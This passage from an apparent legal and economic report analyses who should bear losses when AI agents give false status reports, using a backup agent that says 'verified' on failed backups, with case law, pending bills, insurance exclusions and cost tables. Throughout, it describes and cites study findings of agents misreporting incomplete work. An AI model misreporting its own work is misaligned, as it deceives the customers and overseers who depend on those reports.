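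The patient in the clinic case can challenge the developer's cap more simply, because the patient never agreed to it. The new EU product liability directive also bars manufacturers from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people. The developer's contract with the clinic may still determine who pays in the end. If the clinic had agreed to indemnify the developer, the patient could win damages from the developer, and the clinic would have to reimburse the developer.

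### The alarm companies that allegedly kept quiet

The closest older case on gross negligence is the New York Court of Appeals' *Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc.* (2012). Burglars entered a bank in Lower Manhattan after it closed on a Saturday in March 2004 and spent several hours cutting into the vault with torches. The bank alleged that they took about $590,000 in cash and property worth $927,000 from customers' safe deposit boxes. Nobody alerted the police, and an employee discovered the burglary on Monday morning. ADT had supplied the alarm and Diebold a backup system. Both contracts excluded liability for negligence and capped any liability at $250.

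The bank alleged that both companies had known for weeks or months that the equipment was malfunctioning, but had neither investigated nor told anyone at the branch. The bank's expert counted 17 phone line failures in the three months before the burglary.

New York courts do not let a company use a contract clause to escape liability for gross negligence, meaning conduct that "smacks of intentional wrongdoing" or shows reckless indifference to others' rights. Bad workmanship does not meet that standard. In an earlier case, a New York court protected an alarm company that allegedly fitted too few sensors in a fur dealer's premises and never came back to inspect them. In *Midtown Distributors Corp. v Mutual Central Alarm Services, Inc*, a clause protected a company that had failed to work out that burglars, not birds, had set off the alarm. Abacus made a more serious allegation, that ADT and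 Diebold knew about the malfunctions and kept quiet.

Only the contract claim against ADT for the bank's own losses survived. The court dismissed every claim against Diebold because the bank had agreed to insure itself against theft and seek compensation for any theft only from its insurer. It dismissed the tort claims against both companies because neither owed the bank a duty separate from its contract. The bank could not sue ADT for the safe deposit customers' losses because it had not alleged facts that entitled it to do so. The court was ruling on allegations, and it warned that the bank might fail to prove them.

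*Abacus* would help the wholesaler if the IT firm had seen error messages from this customer's backups and still let the agent send "verified" every night. That would be worse than ADT's alleged silence. The case would help much less if the firm knew only that AI agents sometimes misreport their work, because ADT and Diebold allegedly knew that this bank's alarms were failing, not just that some alarms fail.

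New York's rule also leaves many caps enforceable. In December 2020, the New York Court of Appeals held that allegations of gross negligence in a contract case defeat only clauses that remove liability entirely or limit it to a nominal sum. The $250 cap in *Abacus* was nominal, but a $50,000 cap against a $90,000 share is not, so the developer would probably keep that cap in New York even if it had been grossly negligent. A $3,000 cap would be harder to defend. Anthropic's business terms choose California law for American customers, and California courts do not have to follow New York's decisions.

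### New York's bill on chatbot disclaimers

Two identical bills in New York, S5668 and A222-A, would restrict liability disclaimers for chatbots. The text published by the New York State Senate defines a "proprietor" as anyone who owns, operates or deploys a chatbot used to interact with people. When the chatbot takes the place of a human representative, the proprietor could not disclaim liability for "materially misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information" that causes a user financial loss or other demonstrable harm. Telling users that they were talking to a machine would not be enough to avoid liability.

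The proprietor would avoid this liability if it corrected the information and substantially or completely cured the harm within 30 days of learning about it. Air Canada could easily have cured the harm by giving Jake Moffatt his refund. An IT firm could hardly cure the harm from lost records without paying for the loss.

A separate rule covers bodily harm to users or third parties, and it gives the proprietor no chance to cure. It also applies to anyone who "directs" the chatbot to provide the information, which might include a developer that wrote the chatbot's instructions. The text leaves unclear whether either rule creates new liability or only stops businesses from disclaiming liability they already have. The difference matters to the clinic's patient, who never agreed to a disclaimer and so would gain little from a rule that only bans disclaimers.

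The bill's definition of a proprietor excludes developers that license their technology to a proprietor. If the bill applied to the backup case, the IT firm would lose the $24,000 cap on its liability to the wholesaler, while the developer could keep the $50,000 cap on its liability to the IT firm. But the bill may not apply, because it defines a chatbot as software that simulates human-like conversation, and the backup agent sends much the same message every night.

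The ban on disclaimers is not law. Plural Policy's *S 5668* (2025) shows that the Senate version reached its third reading in March 2025 but went to the Rules Committee that June. It returned to the Internet and Technology Committee on 7 January 2026, according to PRIA's *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information*. New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025) shows that the Assembly version is also in committee and that an amendment removed its exemption for proprietors with 20 or fewer employees. Legislators adjourned in the first week of June 2026, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026), and the bills will lapse if they do not pass by the end of the year. The Senate sponsor announced in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26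 State Budget* that the 2025 budget included some provisions on companion chatbots, but these are separate from the ban.

### What insurers exclude

A small IT firm may be unable to pay $220,000 without insurance. Its errors-and-omissions policy, which covers clients' losses from mistakes in its work, is the most likely to cover the wholesaler's claim. A commercial general liability policy mainly covers bodily injury and property damage, so it would probably not cover the missed orders. The wholesaler may have its own cyber policy that pays to restore lost data.

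According to the law firm Fenwick, cyber and technology policies could once cover AI failures without mentioning AI, but insurers now address AI explicitly, more often to exclude it than to include it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies called CG 40 47. According to Carrier Management (2026), the form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Insurers were increasingly asking state regulators to approve this form and two related ones. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI that includes any trained model able to create text or code. The backup agent and the clinic's agent both meet that definition.

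CG 40 47 matters little to the IT firm, because its general liability policy would rarely cover a purely financial loss anyway. The bigger concern is its errors-and-omissions policy. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that similar exclusions are spreading to that type of policy too. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* describes "absolute" exclusions that remove all cover if the use or development of AI is involved. Under such an exclusion, the firm could lose its cover for the wholesaler's claim even if its technicians had also been careless.

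Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, anticipates disputes over the new exclusions. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they also tend to interpret exclusions in the policyholder's favour. The IT firm would argue that the loss arose from its technicians' failure to test a restore, and the insurer that it arose from the agent's message. But if the firm blames the agent in the wholesaler's lawsuit, it strengthens its insurer's case for refusing to pay.

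Many businesses may not know about the change. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026) that most companies have not bought policies specifically for AI. Kenneally has an interest in the subject, since her company aims to give insurers evidence for pricing AI risk. Even so, if a wholesaler has agreed to a clause like Diebold's, which lets it look only to its insurer, and its policy excludes AI, it may be unable to recover from anyone.

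### New cover and the need for evidence

Some insurers are adapting their policies to agents instead of excluding them. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and agents now raise new questions about cover. An agent that sends a false backup report has not hacked anything, so the wholesaler should check whether its cyber policy covers data lost through an ordinary failure.

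Specialist insurers want evidence about the agents themselves. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such monitoring could prevent an agent from deleting a database, but it would catch a false "verified" only if it also compared the agent's message with the log.

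Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI insurance through Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a model first, and the policy pays out if the model later performs worse than expected. This suits a backup agent that starts misreporting after an update better than one that has always misreported 2% of its backups, because the second agent's performance has not fallen. The IT firm should therefore ask whether the insurer measured both how well the agent copies data and how accurately it reports the results.

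A buyer also has to answer an insurer's questions accurately. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that an electronics manufacturer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. An IT firm could make a similar mistake if it relied on the agent's nightly "verified" reports when stating on an application that it tested its backups. Under England's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer can cancel a business's policy over a careless wrong answer only if it would have refused to insure the business had it known the truth. If it would have charged twice the premium instead, it can halve the payment, leaving the IT firm to pay $110,000 of its $220,000 itself.

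## Comparing the incentives each rule gives developers and deployers

The ruling in the backup case decides who pays for a past loss, but it also affects what other IT firms and developers expect to pay for their next false report. Economists judge liability rules mainly by that second effect. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) set out the standard analysis, in which the best rule maximises what people gain from their activities, minus accident losses and the cost of preventing accidents. He left out legal costs, fairness and people's dislike of risk, and he assumed that courts can tell whether someone took proper care. These simplifications matter in practice.

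### Care and level of activity

Shavell distinguished how carefully people do something from how much they do it. A careful driver still puts pedestrians at some risk with every extra mile. Under negligence, that driver doesn't pay for accidents and so has no financial reason to skip a pointless trip. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident and will weigh each trip against its risk. A company's level of activity is how much it sells. A strictly liable company has to charge enough to cover the harm it causes even when careful, and the higher price discourages uses that aren't worth the risk.

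Courts could in theory ask whether a trip was worthwhile, but they would struggle to say how many miles a person should drive. Shavell added that companies will tend to neglect any precaution that courts leave out of the standard of care, such as research into safety technology. A judge can easily find out whether an IT firm ran a restore check, but would find it much harder to say how much a developer should have spent on research into training models to report accurately.

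When the victims are customers, the best rule depends on what they know about the risk. Shavell's example is food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they will avoid the dirty ones, and restaurants will keep clean without any liability. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant gains nothing by being cleaner than its rivals, but the threat of a negligence claim is enough to make it keep clean. If diners misjudge even the average risk, only strict liability leads them to buy the right number of meals, and the rule must give restaurants a defence when the diner was careless.

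A false assurance damages the wholesaler's knowledge of its risk. That knowledge comes mainly from the nightly message, so a firm whose agent writes "verified" without checking looks the same as a firm that checks.

### The backup example under four rules

The IT firm can run an automatic restore check for $1,000 a year, which cuts the yearly chance of the $400,000 loss from 5% to 1%. The wholesaler can make its own weekly copy for $8,000 a year, which would prevent 90% of the loss if the firm's backup failed.

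| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Restore check | $1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Weekly copy | $8,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Both | $9,000 | $400 | $9,400 |

The cheapest arrangement is for the IT firm to run the check and the wholesaler to rely on it. Adding the weekly copy would cost $8,000 and save only $3,600. Guido Calabresi, another founder of this field, called a party in the firm's position the "cheapest cost avoider".

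| Rule | What happens | Suppliers pay | Wholesaler pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability, wholesaler believes the message | No precautions | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| No liability, wholesaler distrusts the message | Wholesaler makes its own copy | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Negligence | Firm checks, wholesaler relies | $1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Strict liability for both suppliers | Firm checks, wholesaler relies | $5,000, shared | $0 | $5,000 |
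| Strict liability for the deployer only | Firm checks, wholesaler relies | $5,000, all from the IT firm | $0 | $5,000 |

These are the costs before the firm adjusts its fee. In a competitive market, the firm would pass its costs on to the wholesaler, who would end up paying about $5,000 under any of the last three rules.

Without liability, the parties could still reach the $5,000 outcome if the wholesaler could see which firms run the check. It would pay up to $6,000 a year more for a firm that did, because its yearly cost would fall from $10,000 to $4,000. It might, for example, ask to watch a restore every month, but it has no reason to ask if it trusts the word "verified."

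Under negligence, a firm that skips the check expects to pay $20,000 a year in damages, while a firm that runs it pays only the $1,000 for the check. Courts don't need to be very accurate to give firms a reason to run the check, because skipping it costs more on average whenever the wholesaler has more than a 5% chance of winning its case.

Under strict liability, the firm compares $20,000 with $5,000 and also runs the check. But a wholesaler that expects full compensation has little reason to respond to the storage alert, so the rule needs to reduce damages for comparative fault.

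Negligence and strict liability differ in which businesses start using the agent. Suppose another business has a technician whose backups never fail, and switching to the agent would save $4,500 a year before counting the check and the remaining risk. It shouldn't switch, because the check costs $1,000 and the remaining risk costs $4,000. Under strict liability, the fee includes both costs, so the business keeps the technician. Under negligence, the fee includes only the check, so a business that takes "verified" to mean there is no risk will switch.

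### Deployers who cannot inspect the model

Deployer-only liability does well in the table because the IT firm can run the check itself. If the developer could build an equally good check into the agent for $200 per customer, the lowest total cost would be $4,200. But the developer would have no liability incentive to build it, because only the deployer is liable under this rule.

The IT firm could pay the developer to do the $200 check. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a similar supply chain, in which one company provides a model to several competing firms and only those firms bear the cost of accidents. They can train a safer model themselves or pay the provider for more safety training. The IT firm would offer up to $1,000 for the developer's check if it could tell that the check worked. Otherwise, it would run its own for $1,000 and waste $800. Each firm might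 also wait for a rival to pay for an improvement that all of them would receive. The problem is worse when a deployer has no cheap check of its own, as when an agent reports that it has reviewed 400 files and found no security flaws.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that nobody in the supply chain fully understands how the system works. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), model providers generally have more technical expertise, while deployers better understand the setting where the system is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's economics to this situation. When several parties can each reduce the harm, exempting any of them from liability gives that party an incentive to spend too little on prevention.

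*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would let liability for each layer of a system fall on whoever controls that layer. A deployer recorded as the system's owner would not be responsible for layers it can't control. This is sensible, but a false "verified" may come from two layers at once. The IT firm may have asked for a nightly confirmation in its instructions, and the developer's model may have been too prone to give one.

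In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) are less worried about this split. They expect developers and deployers to divide the risk by contract, since both are usually corporations. A hospital chain could realistically negotiate such a contract, but a small IT firm has to accept OpenAI's standard terms, which make the customer responsible for checking the output.

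### Why liability can reduce the supply of information

William Bishop argued in 1980 that full liability for careless statements can leave the public with too little information. Palmer's *Liability for Negligently Performed Financial Services* applies this argument to auditors. Many lenders may use an audit that only the audited company paid for. If the auditor has to compensate all of them for a mistake but can charge only the company, it bears the full cost of its errors but receives only part of the benefit of its audits, so it will produce fewer of them. Schäfer's *Liability of Experts and the Boundary between Tort and Contract* (2002) adds that the paying customer has to cover the expected cost of everyone's claims, while the others use the information for free.

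Palmer proposes that a supplier owe a duty of care to people it charged, or could have charged indirectly, if it could foresee how its work would affect them. Schäfer asks whether the people the rule protects, or the customer, would bear its cost and still want the protection.

The nightly message passes both tests. It is about one customer's data, that customer pays for it, and it is useless to almost everyone else. A free chatbot that answers questions about symptoms is more like the auditor, because its developer can't charge for most of the good it does. Bishop's argument is therefore a better reason to limit liability for free general advice than for an agent's reports on its own paid work.

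Denying liability can also be wasteful. Palmer notes that customers who can't sue will take their own precautions, which typically cost more. He cites a New Jersey decision that called separate investigations by every interested party "so much sand in the economic machine". The wholesaler's $8,000 copy is a precaution of this kind. If the firm runs the check but the wholesaler can't reliably tell, the total cost is $9,400. A message the wholesaler can trust reduces it to $5,000, saving $4,400 a year.

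### Agents that hedge every report

A firm can avoid giving false assurances by giving no assurances at all. For example, the nightly message could become "Backup may be incomplete, please check", and the wholesaler would go back to making its weekly copy. Under strict liability, this change would save a firm that runs the restore check $3,600 by cutting its expected damages from $4,000 to $400, but it would cost the wholesaler $8,000.

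The law of negligent misrepresentation could make this worse. If a court decides that nobody can reasonably rely on a hedged message, the firm can also drop the restore check without owing anything for the message, and the total rises to $10,000.

Liability causes this problem because it penalises only one of the two possible errors. A customer who wrongly relies on a report may sue, but one who spends $8,000 on an unnecessary copy has no claim. Doctors face a similar imbalance. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where some patients can't sue, and estimated in 2019 that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%. They found no measurable harm to patients, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had led doctors to provide care of little value.

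A developer could try to avoid liability for false assurances by training its agent to report accurately or only to sound cautious. Suppose backups fail on 5 nights in 100. An agent that always writes "verified" gives 5 false assurances. One that always writes "please check" gives none, but its messages don't show which backups failed. An accurate agent also gives none, and its customer has to act on only 5 nights. Misrepresentation law treats the accurate agent and the always-cautious one alike, so a developer worried only about lawsuits would choose whichever was cheaper to train.

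Negligence gives developers and deployers an incentive to adopt whatever safeguards judges recognise, and a judge might count a standing warning as one. Strict liability for the lost data gives a better incentive, because a warning that customers ignore prevents no losses and so doesn't reduce liability. But this advantage shrinks if courts reduce damages for every customer who ignored the warning. They should do so only when the warning contained some information about that night's backup, or when checking would have been easy. With no liability, the developer's incentive depends on what customers notice, and they notice a reassuring tone sooner than a failed backup.

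A contract can penalise the firm for hedging as well as for overclaiming. The wholesaler could pay a fee only for nights when the firm confirms a tested backup, and the firm could pay the wholesaler a fixed sum for each false confirmation.

### Thin logs and general-purpose products

*Operational Agency* (2026) treats an AI system's logs and risk assessments as evidence of whether its developer took reasonable care. It says a developer that ignored warning signs is arguably in a weaker legal position than the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*, who never obtained the radios that would have warned them. This approach is fair to victims, but it gives careless companies a reason to record less.

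Suppose the wholesaler would have a 60% chance of proving carelessness with full logs, but only 4% with thin logs. With thin logs, a firm that skips the $1,000 check expects to pay $800 a year in damages, so skipping it is profitable. With full logs, it would expect to pay $12,000. Yao's proposal to hold missing records against the company that controlled them would help. If the wholesaler won as often with thin logs as with full ones, the firm would gain nothing by keeping thin logs. Courts would still have to decide what a proper log contains, and a clinic has privacy reasons not to keep everything. Strict liability makes thin logs less useful to the firm, because nobody has to prove carelessness.

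A developer may also avoid learning who its customers are. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce ties a developer's duties partly to whether it knows the specific context in which customers will use its AI. A developer could respond by selling a "general office agent" without asking whether clinics use it or testing it on messages to patients. This would make the agent more dangerous for clinics. New York's S5668, which exempts developers that license their technology to others, would create a similar incentive.

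*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that companies might escape liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate, and cites research suggesting that companies may deliberately spread responsibility along the supply chain. The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem. As *Regulating AI Agents* explains, a company that changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk legally becomes its provider, and the original provider must cooperate with it. The main duties then fall on a company that may be much smaller than the original developer.

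Developers also have commercial reasons to specialise, since a clinic will pay more for an agent tested in clinics. A developer whose sales records show thousands of clinics will find it hard to argue that use in clinics was unforeseeable.

### Firms too small to pay, and jurors who blame the machine

A firm that would go bankrupt before paying $400,000 doesn't fear the whole loss. Suppose it can pay at most A dollars. Under negligence, running the check removes a 5% chance of losing A. Under strict liability, the firm still pays when a backup fails despite the check, so the check removes only 4 percentage points of risk. The $1,000 check is worthwhile to the firm if:

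- Negligence: 5% × A > $1,000, so A must be above $20,000
- Strict liability: 4% × A > $1,000, so A must be above $25,000

A firm that can pay only $22,000 would therefore run the check under negligence but not under strict liability. A liability cap has the same effect as limited assets, so a firm with the $24,000 cap described earlier would also check only under negligence. Negligence can lose this advantage when carelessness is hard to prove. If the wholesaler could prove it only half the time, the capped firm's expected damages for skipping the check would fall to $600, and it would skip the check under negligence too.

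American jurors may also reduce what suppliers pay by shifting an AI's share of the blame to victims or users. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in AI cases, including one about lost data. The participants divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI, and 36% of them gave the AI some of the blame. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on the measure, at least some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. In the backup case, the false report caused $360,000 of the wholesaler's $400,000 loss, so every ten percentage points of fault that moved to the wholesaler would cut its award by $36,000.

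Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, which means that the victim can collect the whole award from any one of them. This would help the wholesaler if jurors blamed a user who couldn't pay, but not if they blamed the wholesaler itself, because the court deducts the victim's own share first. A 2026 Colorado law instead divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault for some discrimination claims about automated decisions.

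### Strict liability, negligence or compulsory insurance

David Vladeck argued in 2014 that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate losses from advanced AI. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites more recent work by Catherine Sharkey and Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero on holding developers liable for defective design, which would give them a financial reason to build safer products. Gordon-Tapiero has also proposed making companies give up profits they earned unjustly at others' expense.

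The case for strict liability is strong where courts can't identify the right precaution. A strictly liable developer pays for every false report that causes harm, so it gains from any research that makes false reports rarer, even research no judge would have thought to require. The case is also strong for the clinic's patient, who can't take precautions. American courts usually reserve strict liability for dangerous and uncommon activities, which would soon exclude AI agents as they become common. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that how common an activity is should not matter.

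The main objection is that strict liability for AI alone could encourage deployers to keep a less safe alternative. Suppose a clinic's careful staff miss 10 patients in every 10,000, and an agent would miss 5. If the clinic is strictly liable for the agent's mistakes but liable for its staff's mistakes only when they are careless, it pays for 5 missed patients with the agent and for none with the staff. It may therefore keep the staff, leaving 5 more patients in every 10,000 untreated. Supporters could reply that the clinic should be strictly liable whichever method it uses, but that would change medical law far beyond AI.

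Yao and Ketan Ramakrishnan have both proposed ways to adapt fault-based rules to AI. Negligence gives the IT firm a reason to run the check and the wholesaler a reason to act on the storage alert, and it doesn't add the cost of unavoidable errors to the price of useful reports. Yao also values finding out where the work went wrong and who was responsible for preventing the error. But that investigation is expensive and may cost more than a small claim is worth. Yao concedes that strict liability compensates victims better when the evidence is unavailable.

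Michael Faure and Shu Li examined compulsory insurance for AI in 2022. Such insurance would cover harm caused by firms that can't pay for it, and it could also encourage care. If an insurer charged $4,000 a year to firms that run the restore check and $20,000 to firms that don't, every firm would have a good reason to spend $1,000 on the check. Anat Lior describes a "virtuous cycle" in which insurance spreads the risk while tort law shapes behaviour.

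This works only if the insurer can see who runs the check. If the insurer charges every firm the same premium, a firm saves $1,000 by skipping the check. Yao calls this moral hazard and would link premiums to the safeguards each firm has installed. Moral hazard occurs in other fields too. In a 2004 study of American states, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that insuring more drivers led to more road deaths. Compulsory cover would also be difficult to introduce while insurers are adding AI exclusions, because firms couldn't comply if no insurer offered the cover.

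*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests pooled compensation funds as a complement to fault-based liability. One model it cites is the American vaccine fund, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements reached without a government finding that a vaccine caused the injury. A fund like this would help a patient who can't prove that earlier treatment would have worked. But if all developers paid the same levy, none would save money by making its agent more accurate.

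The right rule therefore depends on who was harmed. Negligence, with a presumption against companies that keep poor logs, gives both sides in the backup case good incentives and needs few changes to the law. Strict liability is the better rule in the patient's case, provided it doesn't push clinics towards a less reliable method.

### Public enforcement

All these rules depend on somebody suing. Suppose an agent falsely tells 50,000 customers that it has cancelled their subscriptions, and each loses $60 before noticing. The total loss is $3 million, but few people would hire a lawyer to recover $60, and many American consumer contracts rule out class actions. Where they do, the developer's expected liability is close to zero under both negligence and strict liability.

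A public authority can challenge a company's whole practice in one case. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in state court. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that the company aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice, helped some plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide. The state wants the court to make OpenAI comply with Florida's deceptive trade practices law, stop presenting ChatGPT as safe and limit its collection of children's data. It also wants findings that OpenAI created a public nuisance and breached a duty of care to Florida consumers.

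Under that trade practices law, Florida has to show that a practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, but not that any particular person believed the marketing. It can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A state can also act before anyone suffers a serious loss, and demand internal test results that a customer with a $60 claim would never see. If developers expected cases like this, they would have a reason to measure how often their agents wrongly report that a job is done.

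Florida's case is about how a company described its product, not about an agent's reports on its own work. The same theory would fit a developer that advertised reliable status reports while its own tests showed that many were false. But the orders that EPIC lists would not compensate individual users, and government lawyers have limited time, which they are more likely to spend on deaths and harm to children than on failed backups. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites another public case, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, as a test of whether governments have the practical capacity to regulate AI through existing laws after a breach.

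### Evidence that liability has changed conduct

There is little direct evidence. The clearest example in this field is Aesthetify, which changed its chatbot after a consumer association complained. The change was cheap and quick, but it corrected one false claim without making the chatbot more accurate in general.

Larger companies have also changed their products after lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the family in *Raine v. OpenAI* sued. Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters that November, while Megan Garcia's case was pending. Newspapers, legislators and regulators were also pressing both companies, so nobody can say how much the lawsuits contributed. Both changes are meant to protect children and have little to do with accuracy.

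There is little sign that liability has affected false status reports. In September 2026, every commercial model that Smyth and colleagues tested still gave misleading reports on most of its incomplete reviews. This doesn't prove that liability fails to deter, because no court is known to have made a developer pay for a false status report. Companies have changed their contracts and insurance policies more visibly than their agents' reports, probably because rewriting a clause is cheaper than retraining a model.

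American anaesthetists offer a more hopeful precedent. In the 1980s they paid very high malpractice premiums. Their professional society began studying insurers' files on closed claims in 1985 and adopted standards for monitoring patients the following year. Deaths and premiums fell, although better equipment and drugs also helped. The anaesthetists learned from thousands of detailed files on what had gone wrong, whereas the settlement in Garcia's case, like most settlements, produced no public findings that other developers could use.
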